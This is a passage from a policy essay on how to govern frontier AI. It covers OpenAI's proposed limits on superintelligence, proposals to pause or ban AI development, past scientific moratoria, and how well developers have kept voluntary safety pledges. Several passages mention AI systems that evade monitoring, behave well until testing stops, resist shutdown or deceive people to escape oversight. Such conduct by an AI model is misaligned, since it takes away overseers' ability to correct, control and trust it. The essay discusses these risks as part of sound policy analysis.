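Altman told the public in September that he agreed with "Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal develops a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before each new threshold.

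OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does, because more capable models have been harder to monitor.

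Amodei's second and fifth principles largely overlap with OpenAI's thresholds, but he proposes no limit on intelligence itself. Altman and Brockman propose one that would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as admitting that this is "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

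They would measure progress using perplexity alongside other tests. A tester gives a model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each word, or word fragment, that came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, whereas models can go from failing an ordinary test to passing it within months.

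Perplexity can miss the abilities that matter most for safety. After pretraining, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also measures a single model, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. To compare perplexity across companies, developers would need a common test text, kept out of everyone's training data, and a way to compare models that divide words differently. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity over time, which is a useful start, but its rivals have to do the same.

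The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, mention no law or government action. They leave the final limit to "society" and expect the standards to require some judgement, but don't say whose. A developer that judged its own safeguards generously could continue development. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed limit on how much AI's abilities could grow each year and an international authority, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, that could inspect developers and restrict deployment.

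### Hassabis and the brokers' model

Hassabis's proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) falls between OpenAI's shared standards and Amodei's licensed testers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms. It writes rules for brokers, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its tests without waiting for Congress. Because its tests would come shortly before release, it would catch less than the law Amodei wants.

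FINRA is also less voluntary than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its rules. Expulsion can put a broker out of business. An AI developer that disliked a test result could leave an industry body that lacked similar legal backing.

### Whether the leader should set the pace

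In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, asks why anyone should let Amodei design the rules. He believes that Amodei's fears are sincere but that his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and he wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Karpf argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise it when it gets in the company's way.

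Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei called for an agency with the power to block models, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The charge of self-interest also fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. Anthropic already writes risk assessments and gives evaluators access, so a law requiring both would burden it less than its rivals. The waiting period would burden it more, because the company with the most capable new model would have to leave that model idle in research. But if every developer waited equally long, the companies might keep their current order, which would benefit the leader.

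Karpf is more persuasive about evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that they are there because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may avoid offending the developer, and if they earn a fifth of what its staff earn, they'll eventually apply for jobs there. A law could fix part of this by charging developers a fee that an agency uses to pay the evaluators. Fees on America's national banks already fund the federal agency that supervises them.

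The best evidence for Karpf's suspicion came later, from Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, likes much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that getting as much of his five principles as possible into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, and suggests that someone write the law Amodei describes and see whether the company supports it. The new Congress meets in January, so the answer may come soon.

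### Whether reports and audits would have any force

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, but he doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He can't see how a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic could game one too. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, and kept a separate policy of its own. The document a regulator reads may therefore not be the one the company works from. Having two documents isn't proof of bad faith, since a company may promise more than the law demands.

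He has a similar worry about tests. The major developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Under Amodei's plan, the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But if the law leaves "unacceptable" vague, a developer can argue that its model's risk is acceptable, and officials who depend on that developer's own report will struggle to prove otherwise.

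Mowshowitz suggests embedded evaluators as a partial answer, since they could compare a report with what they see inside the company. He adds that developers have so far not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Liability would also help, since a company that gamed its reports would still risk paying damages.

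## The case for a pause or a ban

Advocates of a pause or a ban share Mowshowitz's doubt that reports and audits would restrain a determined developer. They also argue that a slower race would still end in the same place. Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that people racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the accelerator.

### Why stop rather than slow down

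Nobody can yet show that an AI system more capable than people would stay under human control. Developers judge today's models largely by how they behave in tests. This works as long as people understand the behaviour and can recover from a mistake. But a system that could outwit its testers might behave well until it no longer needed to, so good test results would be little evidence of how it would behave later.

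A mistake could also be permanent. OpenAI could repair its systems after July and carry on, but people who lost control of a much more capable system might never get a second chance. Suppose the chance of losing control for good is *p*, and that this would wipe out everything people stand to gain from AI. If waiting a year would lower that chance by *d* but lose a fraction *c* of the gain, waiting is worthwhile roughly when *d* is greater than *c* × (1 − *p*). With a 10% risk and a year's wait that loses 1% of the gain, waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one percentage point. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree a great deal about how much a year would lower the risk and how much of the gain it would lose.

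Advocates also argue that measures short of a pause or ban would let the race continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that developers would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

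If officials can't tell which models are dangerous, that is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, in which they rule on individual models. It is also a problem for a ban on dangerous models, because officials wouldn't know which models it covers or when they could safely lift it. Limiting the computation used in training would avoid part of this problem, because an inspector can estimate that computation in advance without knowing what the model will be able to do.

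### Four proposals

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. Over 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. They wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if developers refused. No leading developer paused, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

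The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is narrower and has no time limit. Its signatories, who again include Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not cover today's models. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so it works better as a declaration of intent than as a draft law.

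A draft law by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the pause would cover models of the size that prompted the 2023 letter. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before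 public deployment.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the control of advanced AI for over two decades, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check. People could keep using existing AI applications. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

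| Proposal | What would stop | What would end it | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months | Developers, or governments if developers refused |
| Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Left open |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Training, modification and first release of systems above 10^25 operations | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place | US government |
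| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it | Only repeal by Congress | US government |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Members' confidence that development can proceed safely | Member states, which would track chips and check how owners use them |

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw

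The bill's sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The bill they introduced on 23 September covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

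However, the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists six of these: substantially accelerating AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure, resisting shutdown, helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, improving itself autonomously, and deceiving people to escape oversight. The bill makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company.

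Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill reaches far beyond superintelligence. The bill defines the research trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors claim in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right about the models, their bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading is hard to fault. A court might interpret "automate" more narrowly, but few executives would want to take that risk, since decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could be barred from the industry for 10 years, and a company could lose its authorisation and its assets.

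Some people inside the companies support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also supports the bill, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some insiders fear superintelligence too, though working on current systems doesn't make anyone's forecasts about future ones reliable.

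In September the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause at the top of their agenda on the first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. President Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

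Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. It would have to define the term, which the current bill uses once without a definition, according to Reason.

### Whether the time would be wasted

Amodei used to object that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but he no longer does. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised a more lasting objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers learn to align models by testing methods on the most capable ones and seeing what goes wrong. A pause, in her view, would cut off that feedback and leave researchers refining ideas on ageing models.

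This would be a strong objection if researchers had learned most of what they can from current models, but they are nowhere near that point. METR and Redwood's investigators had far more records of a single incident than they could read, and existing models must have produced a great deal of misbehaviour that nobody has examined. It is uncertain how much studying it would help with a far more capable system.

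The wording of a pause also affects how useful it would be. The Sanders-Casar bill would let developers modify a large model to remove precursor traits, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, so some alignment work could continue. But researchers also train models to deceive in order to test whether their methods can detect deception. As Teknófilo describes the exemption, the bill would forbid that experiment, even though a pause should allow such work.

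### Whether hardware would pile up

Another objection, usually called the hardware overhang, is that companies could keep making and buying chips during a pause in training, then use all of them at once when it ended. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation available for the largest training run has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If it kept growing fourfold a year during a two-year pause, developers could then jump straight to a run 16 times as large as the last, skipping the sizes in between at which they might have noticed a problem.

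The real jump would probably be smaller. Part of the past growth came from developers spending more on training, and they would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't train on, though they would still buy some to run models for customers. Governments could also stop the stock of chips from growing. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a separate bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, which would partly do this.

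A regulator could deal with the rest by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow this, because developers would need approval once the pause ended. The objection applies much more strongly to the 2023 letter. It proposed a pause of at least six months and a list of things to work on, and a developer could have spent that time preparing a giant run to start the day after the pause ended.

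During a pause, researchers could accumulate more efficient training methods, just as companies could accumulate chips, by experimenting on small models. They could then apply these methods all at once to large models. This is a good reason for the treaty proposed by MIRI's researchers to restrict research as well as training. But restricting research makes the treaty far more intrusive than a limit on data centres, because governments would have to police what scientists study and publish.

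### What people would lose by waiting

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better science might prevent or cure. If advanced AI would speed up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, a long pause would lead to deaths that could have been prevented.

Casar replies that his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too is excited about its potential for "medical breakthroughs". Researchers could keep using models already on the market. But they would lose more than he suggests, because the pause would forbid fine-tuning large models, so a laboratory couldn't get a frontier model adapted to its own work.

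How much delay is acceptable also depends on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if we give equal weight to everyone who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a much shorter delay, since most of them would die within a century anyway. An elderly patient with an incurable disease might reasonably want no delay. A pause of a year or two is easier to defend on either view than an indefinite ban.

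### Whether only the careful would stop

A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but a law would bind all American developers, including careless ones. The objection then concerns foreign developers, whom it would not bind. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

The bill directs the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the start of the domestic pause wouldn't depend on either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He had already called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. MIRI's researchers also put an agreement between the United States and China first. Its success would depend on whether each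 side could check how the other was using its chips.

Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, is less worried about China than most opponents of a pause are. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier very far if American ones stopped. If he is right, the United States could pause on its own for some time without losing its lead. It still couldn't risk a pause that lasted until scientists reached a consensus, because nobody knows how long that would take.

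### Whether Amodei would accept a pause that bound everybody

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A pause that covered every country would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but not the other two reasons. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei hasn't answered it. In February 2026 he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to Sanders's office, but he already recommends slowing down. Hassabis has been clearer. In January he said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries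 were also pausing.

Amodei would probably still refuse a complete and indefinite stop, judging by his stated reasons. If so, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mostly about whether developers can build these systems safely, and less about China than either side's speeches suggest. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks they can, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Anthropic could answer by publishing which test results or incidents would make it stop.

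### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Scientists have stopped promising research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Other work in molecular biology continued. The letter listed experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria.

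No law required anyone to comply, but Berg later wrote that scientists observed the moratorium universally. They had good reasons to comply. The signatories included inventors of the technique, who were giving up their own experiments. Most laboratories lived on public grants and published their results, so a scientist who ignored the letter would have struggled to hide the work or profit from it. Scientists could also expect the pause to end, because the signatories had called for an international conference early the next year.

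That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions, which were stricter for experiments judged riskier and included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these precautions a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

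The situation in AI resembles, in some ways, the one biologists faced in 1974, when they paused some of their experiments. Only a few organisations can do the most worrying work, many of the warnings come from insiders, and a pause could apply only to the largest training runs. But the biologists had little money at stake, while frontier developers have customers, investors and secrets to protect. The biologists could also make their experiments safer by using a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No one has found an AI equivalent, a model that is useful in the laboratory and harmless if it gets out.

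Even this moratorium did not reach everyone. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering.

### The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a dangerous virus might evolve. In 2012, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt to about a year and then resumed the work. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

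This pause applied only to researchers who wanted federal money. Officials asked everyone else to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for weighing the risks and benefits of such experiments before funding them. Few projects went through that review, partly because officials applied it to a narrow range of work.

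The Sanders-Casar pause would end in much the same way, once officials had written new rules. Starting in 2014, officials took three years to write rules for a handful of laboratories through existing agencies. A new department regulating a whole industry could easily take longer, but a president who disliked the pause could rush out weak rules to end it.

The funding pause worked because virologists depended on the government's money. Frontier AI developers get theirs from investors and customers, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants. But they depend on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

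## Whether developers have kept their voluntary safety promises

The biologists who stopped some of their experiments in 1974 kept a promise that no law enforced. People who favour self-policing expect AI developers to do the same. Developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so their record can now be judged.

Voluntary promises can fail in four ways. A promise may be so vague that nobody can judge whether the company kept it. The company may break it without telling anyone, or openly rewrite it. Some companies never make the promise at all. Precise wording would help with the first problem, but it has no effect on companies that didn't sign.

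### What developers promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the announcement. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated content, report what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

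Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to state the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that threshold. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said other regulatory measures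 would obviously have to accompany it.

It is easy to check whether a company published a document by a certain date. But the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets the companies' approaches "evolve" as long as they publish their reasons. This clause covers the paragraph containing the promise to stop, so a signatory could drop that promise, explain why, and argue that it was still complying.

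### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled their disagreements.

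The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80%, and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Of the eight commitments, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of either 17% (in the paper's summary) or 23% (in its results). The figures differ apparently because Palantir gets no points in the summary but full marks in the table.

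A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues measured what companies could show in public, and a company may have done more than it disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required public disclosure, and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. Asking for public evidence is still fair, since the companies made their promises publicly.

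High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them passed automatically because they make no models that produce images or sound. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, but the first seven may already have been doing most of what they promised. To find out whether the promises changed anything, we'd need to know what each company did before it signed.

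Vague wording caused much of the difficulty. One commitment included "protecting children", and Meta earned the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, nearly a quarter. If two researchers with the same list of questions can't agree, a company can honestly disagree with its critics about whether it kept a promise.

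### Missing frameworks and late reports

By December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the original 16, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Some of the missing companies had little to do with frontier models by then. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit. But Mistral and Zhipu were still building large models, and their promise only required them to publish a document.

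Some companies that published a framework still did not keep their full promise. METR found that only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised to halt in the extreme case. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the commitments, judged in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had fallen short. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. The group applied a strict test, counting a company as falling short if it missed any part of the promise. Still, xAI had met the deadline only with a draft, and it took about six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

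Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. We should expect a young industry to do badly by the standards of nuclear power. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which is a fairer comparison because some developer has already promised each of those practices.

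Many of the frameworks commit companies to so little that they would be hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that says it will pause "as appropriate" can always say later that a pause wasn't appropriate. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate.

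Companies have also published safety reports on particular models late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 in April because it didn't consider the model a frontier one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and took about six weeks to publish a report. Google and OpenAI could largely define "experimental" and "frontier" for themselves, so critics couldn't easily prove a breach.

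Precise promises can fail too. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its computing power, so the public learned of the shortfall only when people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

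A developer that is late to keep a promise may still keep it. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico found the following April that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

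### Companies that never signed

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they could not break them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies whether or not they signed anything. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The nine scores average about 1.3 on a scale where an A is worth 4, which is roughly a D+. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and none got better than a D+ in that area.

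Signing was a poor predictor of a developer's grade. Mistral signed in Seoul and finished last, below DeepSeek, which didn't sign. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed and scored 0.88, while Alibaba scored 0.87 without signing. A government that wants safer developers therefore gains little from collecting more signatures if nobody follows up on them.

The index has a built-in slant, because the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The panel also grades companies against its members' idea of good practice as well as against what the companies promised. These problems give reason to distrust small differences between grades, but they can hardly explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

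The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approach dangerous levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concludes from this that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Anthropic's pledge is the best one to follow closely because it came first and the company published each change.

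### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to need stronger safeguards than it had ready. It said it could loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

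Version 2, published in October 2024, gave Anthropic more flexibility. In a footnote, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge publicly how large the risk was and press the US government to act.

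In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic announced the change, so this was not a silent breach, but the timing will naturally make people wonder whether the company could have met the old standard.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it both has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to tell the public more, through a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

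Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. On this view, a company that stopped would also be unable to study the strongest models. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to set rules for all developers, but the US had passed no such federal law. Testing was less conclusive than the company had expected, so it often couldn't clearly tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security levels alone, since these required keeping out a determined state's spies.

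Members of the Future of Life Institute's panel complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge. The complaint is hard to answer, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the pledge would have been good reasons never to make a firm one. But it did make one, benefited from a reputation for caution for more than two years, and then withdrew the pledge as competition tightened.

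The new condition will rarely be met if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, so it could sincerely persuade itself that it doesn't have to pause.

Anthropic announced no pause in training while its firm pledge was in force, but it delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after weakening the pledge. A company's promises are evidently a poor guide to what it will do. The delay is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but the overall record is discouraging for anyone who hoped to rely on pledges.

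### Promises that depend on rivals

When OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

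These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help from OpenAI's customers protects few people. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer's control is an additional danger regardless of what the first one does.

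Other developers' frameworks also depend on what competitors do, though less obviously. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its decision to adopt some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how far it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once a competitor's model makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so Meta can release the model without crossing the threshold.

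Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose every developer promises only to be a little safer than the least careful one. If that developer drops a safeguard, the others may each drop most of theirs and still keep their promises. xAI, which got an F in the index, would then have more influence over the industry's standards than Anthropic.

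### Promises kept at a cost

Developers have kept some promises that cost them money. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The same case shows how narrow a kept promise can be. An interviewer later pressed Amodei about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that this didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision. But a company that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't be sure the customer stayed within those limits.

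Anthropic also kept its word when it launched Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need level 3 protection, so it added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. Such filters take computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Two months later, OpenAI took the same precaution with an agent in ChatGPT. Both companies had written these thresholds down in advance and acted on them before anyone had proved that their models would cause harm. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, particularly when it names a specific danger and response.

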